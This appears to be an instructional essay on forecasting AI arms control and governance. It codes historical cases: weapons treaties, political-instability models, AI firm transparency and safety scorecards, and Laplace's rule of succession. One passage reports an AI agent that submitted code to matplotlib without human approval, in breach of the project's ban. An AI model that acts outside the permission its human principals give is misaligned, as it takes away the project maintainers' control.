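An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the other side. Low distinguishability between military and commercial production makes cheating harder to detect. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited arms production in Germany, where many of the 7,000 factories could make both military and commercial goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, disguised its artillery production as railway work. Allied inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits. Germany had to accept these visits because it had lost the war, but states that negotiate as equals can refuse them.

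High integration makes inspections riskier for the state that admits them. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones also learn how the country makes all its other drones, and perhaps some trade secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about the country's tanks or ships.

The two variables give four groups, each with its own prediction.

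| Group | Prediction | Episodes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Few obstacles to agreement | 2: rockets from 1970, space technology until 1970 | Agreements on both |
| Indistinguishable and integrated | A "dead zone": cheating is hard to detect and inspections reveal too much | 5: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 | One agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, with major verification problems |
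| Indistinguishable and niche | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can accept inspections | 6: nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology until 1953, rockets until 1970, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles | Agreements on the first three, none on the others |
| Distinguishable and integrated | Inspections are risky, but states need fewer of them | 16, mostly conventional weapons such as aircraft, warships and artillery | Agreements on many |

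The form of the agreements also fits the predictions. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could see what kind of ship a yard was building. When states did inspect conventional weapons, they restricted where and when inspections could take place. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at named ports of entry.

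Nuclear technology needed much closer inspection, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons let international inspectors into their civilian plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how but, as one would expect with a niche technology, they raised no fears about the rest of their armed forces or industry.

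Vaynman and Volpe treat five of the 29 episodes as neutral. Other factors made limits on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles unattractive, and victors imposed the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes after wars. Motor vehicles arguably also belong in the neutral group, since states apparently had little to gain from limiting cars and lorries, however easy the inspections were.

### Rockets, satellites and the need for dates

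In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both military and civilian sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had diverged. The superpowers were putting long-range missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit their missiles in the SALT talks. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the divergence explains this change better than improvements in spy satellites do. They cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that attributed the change to the rockets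 themselves, which had come to need different designs and facilities.

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit but did not provide for verification, because American officials thought they could spot such weapons themselves. During the 1970s satellites became more versatile, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses came to rely on satellites for navigation, surveillance and communications. The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time.

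Giving each technology a single code for its whole history would misrepresent both cases. Coding space technology as always "indistinguishable and integrated" would make the 1967 treaty look like a counterexample to the theory, and coding rockets as always "distinguishable and niche" would make the 1964 failure look like one too. Coding by period removes both counterexamples, but a coder who knows when the treaties came could easily put the boundary just before them, so there is good reason to check how the dates were chosen. The intelligence estimates of 1962 and 1971 give the boundary for rockets some independent support. A stricter procedure would date the change from engineering records before looking at the treaties.

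### How far to trust the codes

Vaynman and Volpe knew how every negotiation had ended when they coded the technologies. They studied the full set of cases, which prevented them from picking only favourable ones, and published their codebook and case studies so that others can check their work. They could still have unconsciously coded borderline cases to fit the outcomes they knew.

Some of the evidence for a code can also come from the talks that the code is supposed to explain. The codebook tells coders to record whether anyone at the time worried about telling military and civilian uses apart, and negotiators often voice this worry. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because many systems with other purposes could attack satellites, and that inspections could reveal too much. If a coder calls satellites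 indistinguishable because of this report and then uses the code to explain why the talks failed, the argument is circular. Such reports may also be biased, because a government that doesn't want a treaty has a motive to call it unverifiable.

The Soviet negotiators' requests are better evidence for the same code. They repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons, although the Americans considered it civilian. This suggests that both sides found the uses hard to tell apart, and that the Americans weren't just making excuses. The physical changes in spacecraft are better evidence still, because they don't depend on anyone's negotiating position.

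The study also deliberately leaves out politics. Vaynman and Volpe ask what difference technology makes if everything else is equal, and they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too. In the history of rockets, the balance of power changed as well. A freeze in 1964 might have preserved an American lead, which would have given the Soviets a reason to refuse even if verification had been easy. By the time of the SALT talks, the superpowers had reached rough parity in nuclear forces. Explanations based on technology and on the balance of power both predict failure in 1964 and success in the 1970s, so we cannot tell from these two episodes which is right.

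The missile and anti-satellite talks make a better comparison because the same two governments held both. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were stalling, six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the period of better relations. In 1987 they agreed on detailed missile inspections but still could not agree on how to verify an anti-satellite ban. Poor relations alone can't explain why one set of talks succeeded and the other failed. However, the superpowers may have valued the two kinds of weapon differently, and neither of Vaynman and Volpe's variables measures that.

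The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the only agreement in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe say it supports their theory because it had major verification problems. Having no agreement would also have supported the theory, but a convention with effective inspections that states accepted would have counted against it. Vaynman and Volpe defend counting both outcomes as support by saying they are explaining the obstacles states face and how agreements deal with them, as well as whether states sign.

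A forecaster needs a simpler rule, which is to code the outcome by the question being forecast. The convention counts as a failure on the treaty question from the previous section, which requires foreign inspections, but would count as a success if the question were whether states would sign any limit at all. Politics also contributed to the convention's weakness. War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, attributes the failure of later talks on a protocol partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. High integration would lead one to expect at least the dispute over confidentiality.

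### When two coders disagree

One way to test a codebook is to have two people apply it separately and compare their codes. Suppose they each code 24 technologies as high or low on distinguishability and agree on 20 of them, or 83%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each coder uses "high" for half the technologies, two people who coded at random would agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the coders improved on that:

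kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.83 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.67, so the coders achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 20 matches are weaker evidence of reliable coding when one code is much more common. If both coders rate 20 of the 24 technologies as high, chance agreement is (20/24)² + (4/24)², or about 72%, and kappa falls to 0.40. The coders may have agreed on the many easy cases and disagreed on most of the difficult ones. A report on coding should therefore include kappa, the number of matches and a list of the disagreements.

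Published studies already disagree in this way about nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe code it as indistinguishable. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, codes it as separable, because inspectors can monitor how far a state has enriched its uranium. Both are accurate, since a plant that makes reactor fuel looks from the outside like one that makes material for bombs, but an inspector with instruments can tell which it is producing. The codebook could resolve this by specifying whether coders should judge the technology before or after inspectors arrive. Vaynman and Volpe need it judged before, since they use the variable to predict how much inspection an agreement will require.

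A disputed code can matter a great deal when the groups are small. Recoding nuclear technology as distinguishable would move it into the group with the best prospects and increase that group from two episodes to three. High agreement between coders doesn't prove that the codes are right, because two coders who have read the same histories and know which treaties succeeded may make the same mistakes.

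### Desirability and feasibility

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) centers on the variable missing from the anti-satellite comparison, how much states value a weapon. It reviews attempts since ancient India to restrict weapons and argues that a restriction's success depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horror, which includes its tendency to kill civilians or upset the political order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply in practice, whether others can verify compliance, and how many states must take part.

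Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have done far more to give up chemical ones. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the decisive advantage that nuclear weapons confer. Between the wars, states agreed to restrict submarine attacks instead of banning submarines, but those limits proved infeasible in wartime and collapsed. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans usually last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They also find that a treaty's legal status makes little difference, because states hold back mainly for fear that their enemies will respond in kind.

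The scheme covers more of what matters than Vaynman and Volpe's does, but it is harder to code. Scharre and Lamberth summarise 44 historical entries in a table that lists the weapon, the kind of rule, its motive and its success. They discuss desirability and feasibility in the text but don't rate each entry on either, so nobody can count how often desirable and feasible limits succeeded. Perceived horror is especially hard to code. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing one, yet states have banned blinding lasers. If a coder infers that a weapon was seen as horrible because it was banned, the horror can't then be used to explain the ban.

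Their table also lists mostly adopted rules and restraint that held, and they rate only six entries as outright failures. It omits talks that produced nothing, such as the 1964 missile freeze talks, so a success rate calculated from it would be biased by selection on the outcome.

The two studies also define success differently. Scharre and Lamberth rate anti-satellite restraint in the 1970s and 1980s as a success because the superpowers tacitly held back from deploying such weapons, while Vaynman and Volpe treat the same period as a series of failures because the superpowers signed no agreement. Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention generally successful, judging it by what states did, while Vaynman and Volpe stress its weak verification. A forecaster who combined the two datasets without noticing this would be mixing different measures of success.

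### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to be indistinguishable from civilian AI, because any sign of its purpose would lie in the source code. They also expect AI to become highly integrated, so that states will refuse to reveal their algorithms for fear of exposing other military systems and commercial products. Together, these traits put AI in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same two variables and also concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

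This conclusion goes beyond the cases that Vaynman and Volpe studied. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, and they exclude enabling technologies from their set of cases. (Whether AI counts as a weapon is a separate dispute.) In an appendix, they code 12 of the excluded technologies to show what difference this exclusion rule makes. They code ten of these, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as indistinguishable and integrated.

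They had a good reason to leave these technologies out. Adding the ten would have tripled the number of cases in the dead zone, from 5 to 15, without adding any agreements, and would have made their theory look much stronger. But they believed that states had little reason to limit electricity or the telegraph, so the absence of treaties is little evidence about verification. The exclusion makes their study of weapons fairer, but it also means that the evidence for the forecast about AI includes none of the technologies most like AI.

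The appendix states that there have been no international agreements, or even serious proposals, to limit the excluded technologies. This is too strong for electronics. Scharre and Lamberth describe the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries restrict exports of weapons and dual-use technologies. Its control lists include electronics and computers, and Vaynman and Volpe count multilateral export controls as agreements elsewhere in the appendix. However, these controls limit what members may sell to others, but not what they may build.

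Scharre and Lamberth agree that states could not realistically ban all military AI, but the schemes differ on particular uses. They note that states never tried to ban industrial technology as a whole, but did restrict some of its products, such as poison gas and expanding bullets. Their *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* calls AI arms control "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances".

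They suggest four ways to verify such limits. States could let inspectors examine software, although a state could change it as soon as the inspectors left. They could limit physical features, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether or not AI controls them. They could regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how an autonomous ship acts near other vessels. Finally, they could control the chips that train advanced models. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend regulating behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, but warn that other states could respond only after the damage was done.

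Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to code. Vaynman and Volpe give AI one code for integration and one for distinguishability. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) applies the same variables to *foundation models*, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, codes these models as highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish, but argues that their distinguishability varies over the course of their development and use.

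Data, algorithms and computing power can all serve civilian or military purposes, though Hickey thinks computing power offers the best chance of telling the two uses apart. A finished model is harder to classify, since one that helps doctors diagnose patients could also help medics on a battlefield. Deployment can make the purpose clearer if turning the model into a military system takes a lot of time and money. Hickey compares this to nuclear technology, where states may cooperate in tracking fissile material and still compete over deploying weapons.

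Chips look like a more promising target for controls than software because they are physical objects and only a few countries control key steps in making them. Lamberth and Scharre argue that a ban on supplying advanced chips could work even if some leaked through, because training a leading model takes thousands of them. A ban would be much less useful once a model existed, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it and people can copy the finished model. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021.

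The treaty in the previous section's question would cap the computing power used to train any model, military or civilian. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide what a model was for, which would remove much of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe's first variable describes. Cold War negotiators made a similar choice when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

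Inspectors would still have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but differed in its warheads. Trained experts could check such missiles by physical measurement, but the paper argues that there is no comparable method for detecting harm from AI in advance. A cap on computing power gives inspectors a quantity to measure, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving ordinary customers.

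War on the Rocks argues that other states could monitor large clusters of chips because they need so much power, cooling and networking equipment, but that the same cluster may serve scientists, businesses, spies and soldiers. That makes integration high and leaves distinguishability in doubt. If inspectors can measure training without seeing much else, the cap resembles the limits on aircraft and warships, many of which states managed to negotiate. If they would need to examine the software and data, the cap belongs in the dead zone. Until engineers settle which is true, the coder should record both codes and check how much the forecast changes between them.

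## Coding firms and states on common variables

With only 29 episodes, Vaynman and Volpe could not fit a model to some of their cases and test it on the rest. Researchers who study political crises can do this because every country adds an observation each year. The best-known attempt comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the group's model, which uses four facts about a country to forecast instability two years ahead.

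### Matching unstable countries with stable ones

An episode of instability could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a sudden collapse of democracy or central government, or a campaign of mass killing by the state. These events often cluster, so Goldstone and colleagues treated events in one country less than five years apart as a single episode. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003. The record covers about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so an episode began in only 1.9% of them. For 117 of the episodes, they had reliable data from two years before they began.

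The researchers borrowed their method from medicine, where studies of a rare disease compare patients with similar people who stayed healthy. For example, for each country in sub-Saharan Africa that became unstable in 1969, they randomly chose three others in the region that had been stable at least from 1965 to 1971. They then compared all four countries as they were in 1967. Without this matching, the comparison might mostly have shown that African countries had more crises than European ones. They selected 351 stable controls this way, then drew two more sets to check that the results held.

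Goldstone and colleagues deliberately selected their sample on the outcome, then corrected for this before they estimated each country's risk. A quarter of their sample became unstable, compared with 1.9% of all country-years, so k in the earlier rule about odds is about 17.

### The four variables

The researchers tried many variables and kept those that improved the model's accuracy. Regime type was the strongest predictor. Partial democracies with factionalism, where leaders face competitive elections but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all, had the highest odds of instability, about 37 times those of full autocracies (95% interval 13.5 to 101).

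The second variable was infant mortality. A country at the 75th percentile had 6.6 times the odds of one at the 25th. Having at least four neighbours in armed conflict multiplied the odds by 22, though the interval ran from 3 to 142. State discrimination against a minority roughly doubled the odds. The model multiplies these figures, so a factional partial democracy that discriminates has about 71 times the odds (36.9 × 1.93) of an otherwise similar full autocracy that does not.

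Income, population, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant once these four variables were in the model. A variable can help with forecasting without being a cause. Infant deaths, for example, probably don't start civil wars, but they may indicate how poor a country is and how well its government works.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that the regime variable was partly circular, because coders counted low-level violence, such as voter intimidation, as evidence of factionalism. This resembles the problem with coding satellites from negotiators' complaints. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest to the model. The effect of regime type barely changed, which suggests that regime type was not just a sign of violence already under way.

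### What 80% accuracy means

The researchers set a cut-off that made the model about equally accurate for unstable and stable countries. Predicting two years ahead, it correctly classified 80.3% of the onsets (94 of 117) and 81.8% of the controls. The paper's text gives 81.7% for the onsets, which is impossible with 117 cases. That figure matches 94 of 115, and the paper elsewhere uses a smaller dataset with 115 onsets. Accuracy fell to 75% when predicting four years ahead.

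These figures come from a sample in which a quarter of the countries became unstable. A harder test covered every eligible country from 1995 to 2004. For each year, Goldstone and colleagues estimated the model using data from earlier years and flagged the fifth of countries with the highest predicted risk.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

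The model correctly flagged 18 of the 21 onsets, or 86%, but only 18 of its 251 warnings, or about 7%, were followed by an onset. Instability began in 1.7% of these country-years, so a warning raised the probability about fourfold, and the absence of one lowered it to 0.3%. The warnings are useful for deciding which countries to watch, but they don't justify predicting a crisis in any one of them.

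Overall accuracy is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. The model classified 81% of the country-years correctly, but always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time and missed every crisis. Figures from the matched sample can also mislead. In that sample, 87% of the riskiest tenth became unstable, compared with about 11% in the test on all countries (14 onsets in a tenth that would contain about 125 country-years).

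The test was also less independent than it looks. The researchers had chosen their four variables using data up to 2003, and only four of the 21 onsets were new to them. They also updated the model every year, so the forecast for 1996 used countries' data from 1994 but a model that included the crises of 1995, which a forecaster working in 1994 could not have known about.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2020), in *The Future Is a Moving Target*, tested the model on later years. They found that its accuracy varied considerably over time, peaked in the decade the original test covered, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which hit autocracies, where the model tends to predict stability, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

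*Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) used the Task Force's data to propose two new minimal models, for forecasts one and two years ahead. But a new model doesn't remove the problem that Bowlsby and colleagues found, so a forecaster has to keep checking any such model against recent events, even if it did well when it was published.

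### Scoring AI firms

Scorecards for AI firms resemble the first half of the Task Force's work because they give every firm a value on the same variables. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Most firms reported on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the evidence for six others.

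In 2025, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the recent fall is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was also the first to change the indicators. The rise in 2024 also followed a change of method. The researchers had begun asking firms for reports, and firms released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. A trend line through the three averages would therefore mix changes in what firms disclose with changes in procedure.

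The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers a wider range of practices. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine firms for 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts graded the firms in the domains they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

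The experts chose their own weights for the indicators within each domain, but every domain counts equally towards the overall grade. Governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If an expert weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each governance indicator would affect the overall grade two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 firms' public disclosures using a guide based on eight commitments that firms had made to the US government. On average, firms earned a little over half of the available marks. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

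### Disclosure and conduct

A firm that scores zero for protecting model weights may have poor security or may keep its security arrangements secret. The Future of Life Institute leaves investment in this kind of security out of its index because firms rarely disclose it. The institute also acknowledges that it can't independently verify firms' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

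Written policies can also differ from conduct. The institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company. The same gap exists in government. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 45 federal requirements on AI, in which fewer than 40% could be verified from public records as carried out.

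A codebook for firms should record separately what a firm promised, what it says it did and what an outsider has confirmed. For testing before release, for instance, these entries would come from the firm's safety policy, its report on the model and an independent evaluator. The codebook also needs a value for "unknown", because when a firm discloses nothing, recording "no" will make it look careless, and leaving it out will make the industry look better than it is.

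Even a good measure of conduct may not predict later outcomes. Goldstone and colleagues showed that countries with high scores became unstable more often two years later, but none of the three scorecards for AI firms comes with similar evidence. To get it, a forecaster would have to choose an outcome, such as whether a firm publishes its safety tests before releasing its next model, and check whether firms with higher scores do so more often.

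A firm can weaken a pledge only if it has made one, so a fair test of whether high safety scores predict broken pledges would include only firms that had made similar pledges. It would also use their scores from before any of them changed course. The four firms with the highest grades in the *AI Safety Index* are the same four that the Future of Life Institute says have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. However, at least three of the other five have never published a safety framework, so they may have had no such pledge to weaken.

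A total score can hide differences in the variable that matters for a particular forecast. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the rules that six open-source software organisations apply to code written with AI. It rates each organisation from 0 to 5 on six dimensions, including disclosure, enforcement and licensing. Matplotlib, a charting library, and OpenInfra, a foundation for infrastructure software, both scored 18 out of 30, but Matplotlib scored 5 for enforcement and 1 for licensing, while OpenInfra scored 2 and 4.

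In February 2026, an AI agent working without human approval submitted code to matplotlib and to SymPy, a mathematics library. Matplotlib's policy banned such submissions, and a maintainer closed this one. SymPy's policy assumed that a human was responsible for every contribution, so it did not cover the case. Manita and Amari gave matplotlib a 4 and SymPy a 2 for responsibility, the relevant rating. These scores fit what happened, but Manita and Amari knew about the incident when they assigned them, so the fit doesn't show that the ratings can predict future incidents.

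### Six attempts at self-governance

Scorecards describe firms today, but a forecaster may also want to know whether an industry has ever restrained itself. A researcher on a summer fellowship looked for past efforts in which private actors limited the risks of a technology with little government involvement. The researcher found 20 leads through searches and enquiries, and spent one to two hours on each. Each effort was rated 5 (high), 3 (moderate) or 1 (low) on whether private actors led it, whether it addressed harm to third parties, and whether it concerned a technology. The first and third criteria counted double, so an effort rated 5, 3 and 5 would score (10 + 3 + 10) / 5, or 4.6.

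Seven efforts seemed similar enough to AI, but the researcher dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six included the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign of 1939–40 to keep nuclear research from Germany, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for recombinant DNA. The others involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, manufacturers of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology. The researcher judged Szilard's campaign and Asilomar the most successful, although Szilard's success is debatable.

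The researcher also wanted to rate how far the participants' interests conflicted and how complex the risks were, but an hour's reading per case was not enough. This is a serious omission for AI, where firms compete and a pause would hurt some more than others. The participants at Asilomar had careers at stake, but they were not all competing to sell the same product.

Five factors seemed to favour self-governance:

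- People saw the risk as real and pressing.
- The government seemed likely to step in if nobody else did.
- The field was small.
- Gatekeepers such as journals and large customers supported the effort.
- So did scientists with strong reputations.

The evidence for each factor comes from a few comparisons. The nanotechnology effort, in which the risk was less prominent, failed, as did the synthetic biology effort, which had no gatekeepers. Four companies controlled 80% of the market for synthetic DNA, which made it easier for manufacturers to coordinate. Szilard's campaign went ahead without any apparent threat of regulation, so an effort can begin without one.

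Six cases can't show how much each factor matters. They cover at most six of the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no factors. Even a simple model, in which each factor adds a fixed amount to the chance of success, has six unknowns (the five amounts and a starting level). Such a model will usually fit six cases perfectly even if it is wrong, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

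One reader suggested turning the ratings into numbers and testing whether they correlate with success. With only six cases, a strong correlation could easily arise by chance. Suppose each factor were present in two of the six cases, chosen at random. There are 15 ways to choose two cases from six, so any one factor has a 1 in 15 chance of matching the two most successful cases exactly. With five such factors, the chance that at least one matches is about 29%.

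The researcher conceded most of this, acknowledging that the ratings were subjective, that several cases came from biotechnology, that no single factor was decisive, and that it was hard to tell how much each one mattered. The researcher also admitted not being a historian and was wary of inferring causes from the order of events.

The researcher also selected on the outcome. He or she wanted to explain what makes self-governance efforts more likely, but studied no technology with similar risks where nobody tried to organise restraint. The five factors are still worth including in a codebook for a larger set of cases, and the researcher deserves credit for publishing the ratings so that others can revise them.

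### When cases copy one another

Adding more firms or states helps less than it seems to, because they influence one another. Apache, a foundation that supports open-source software, introduced a voluntary label for AI-generated code in 2023. Manita and Amari describe how OpenInfra later adopted the same label and made it mandatory. Coding these as two independent decisions would count the same idea twice.

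AI firms show similar signs. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic discloses much the same things as OpenAI, and Amazon much the same things as Google. Anthropic met all but two of the transparency indicators that OpenAI met. One firm may be imitating the other, or both may face similar pressures, but either way the second firm in each pair adds little new information. The dependence is sometimes explicit, as when a firm makes its pledge to pause conditional on what its competitors do.

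The spread of AI laws raises the same problem. Gaikwad and colleagues report that the number of US state AI laws rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced models, and New York's governor presented her state's law as building on California's. States also share a national government, and Congress has considered overriding their AI laws. If it did, many could lose force on the same day.

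Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost when cases fall into groups:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between cases in the same group. Suppose 50 states fall into five groups of ten, and states in the same group tend to follow one another, with a correlation of 0.5. The effective number of cases is 50 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine. If 10 of the 50 states have passed a law, the adoption rate is 20%, but accounting for the correlation raises the 95% margin of error on that rate from about 11 percentage points to about 26.

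When a state passes a law, the states that tend to copy it become more likely to pass one too, so a forecaster who can tell who copies whom can use the first law as evidence. Goldstone and colleagues used this kind of dependence when they included conflict in neighbouring countries as a variable. A coder of AI laws could likewise record whether another state had already passed a similar law, and whether the new one reuses its wording. The coder should use only what was known at the date of the forecast, because a state that acted later can't have been the model.

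### Language models as coders

Because there are so many laws to read, researchers have started using language models to help code them. Gaikwad and colleagues used model-assisted coding on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states, and people reviewed the results. Their framework distinguishes duties that bind government agencies from rights that affected people can invoke. North Carolina's rules, for example, direct agencies to notify people an AI system may affect, but state that the rules create no enforceable right.

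A person or model coding in a hurry could see the word "notify" and record that residents have a right to be told. The codebook has to define a right as something a person can invoke, and the coder has to read far enough to find the sentence that denies residents that right. Asking a model to quote the passage behind each code makes such mistakes easier to spot.

Wan and colleagues used AI agents for an earlier step, finding evidence of what firms disclose. The agents found useful information, but not reliably enough to replace human searching, and the researchers checked every item the agents found. Such checks catch false evidence but can't reveal documents the agents missed, so someone also has to search independently for at least a sample of firms.

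Before relying on a model's codes, a forecaster should compare them with codes that people assigned to the same documents without seeing the model's answers. Overall agreement can be as misleading here as it is with political crises. Suppose 20 of 1,000 legal provisions create a right, and a model finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). The model agrees with the human coders on about 95% of provisions, but only 18 of the 67 it flags (27%) are correct, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.40.

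Such a model could still save a lot of work, since people would need to read only the 67 flagged provisions to remove the false ones. Finding the two it missed is harder, because a random check of 100 unflagged provisions would have about an 80% chance of including neither. If missing a right would seriously distort the forecast, it's better to set the model to flag more provisions and accept more false alarms.

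Running the same model twice is a weak check, because both runs may repeat the same misreading. A language model's training data probably includes how Asilomar ended, so hiding the outcome of a famous case from the model may be as hard as hiding it from a historian. Documents published after the training data ends make a better test, because the data is less likely to include what happened next.

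## Turning coded cases into a probability

The simplest estimate of the probability is the share of coded cases in which the outcome occurred. This works badly with only a few cases. If none of five attempts produced a treaty, the share is 0%, but five failures can't show that a treaty is impossible.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction in the 18th century, the *rule of succession*:

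probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of cases in which the outcome occurred and n is the total number of cases. The rule in effect adds two imaginary cases to the record, one success and one failure. These change the estimate a lot when n is small and very little when n is large. With 20 successes in 100 cases, the rule gives 21/102, or 20.6%, close to the plain share of 20%.

The arms control codes put five episodes in the dead zone (indistinguishable and integrated): cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones from 2006, biotechnology from 1953 and space technology from 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. One success in five gives (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 29%.

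The treaty question counts only agreements with working inspections as successes, so the convention is a failure. That leaves no successes in five cases, and the rule gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 14%.

### How far to trust five cases

Laplace's rule treats every true success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. A true rate of 10% would produce five failures in a row 59% of the time, while a true rate of 50% would do so only 3% of the time. Five failures therefore make low rates more likely than moderate ones, but don't rule out moderate ones.

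A 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of this updated belief. It runs from almost 0% to 46% for no successes in five, and from 4% to 64% for one success in five. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, s + 1, n − s + 1) gives the lower end, and replacing 0.025 with 0.975 gives the upper end.

Recoding the convention from a success to a failure halved the estimate, from 29% to 14%. With ten times as many cases, recoding one success as a failure would lower the estimate only from 21% (10 successes in 50) to 19% (9 in 50). When there are as few as five cases, the forecaster should publish both estimates and say which coding decision accounts for the difference.

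Even an interval from 4% to 64% is too narrow, because it accounts only for the sampling error from having just five cases. It assumes that the coder made no mistakes, that the five episodes were independent, and that AI belongs with them. But the same few governments took part in much of this history, so the episodes may not be independent, and the previous sections gave reasons to doubt that AI belongs in the dead zone if a treaty caps computing power.

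The forecaster also chooses which imaginary cases to add. Some statisticians prefer half a success and half a failure, known as the Jeffreys prior, which gives 25% for one success in five real cases and 8% for none. A forecaster who thinks such agreements are rare could add one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, which gives 13% and 7%. With only five real cases, much of the estimate comes from what the forecaster believed beforehand.

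### Shares, years and negotiations

None of these figures account for time. The five episodes lasted between 14 and 135 years, averaging 63, while the treaty question allows about ten years. A technology with a 29% chance of an agreement over several decades has a much lower chance over one decade.

Counting years instead of technologies deals with this. The record contains 51 years of cyber weapons, 135 of motor vehicles, 14 of drones, 67 of biotechnology and 50 of space technology, which makes 317 technology-years up to 2020. One agreement in 317 years is a rate of about 0.3% a year. The chance of at least one agreement in ten years is then:

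1 − (1 − 0.00315)¹⁰ = 3.1%

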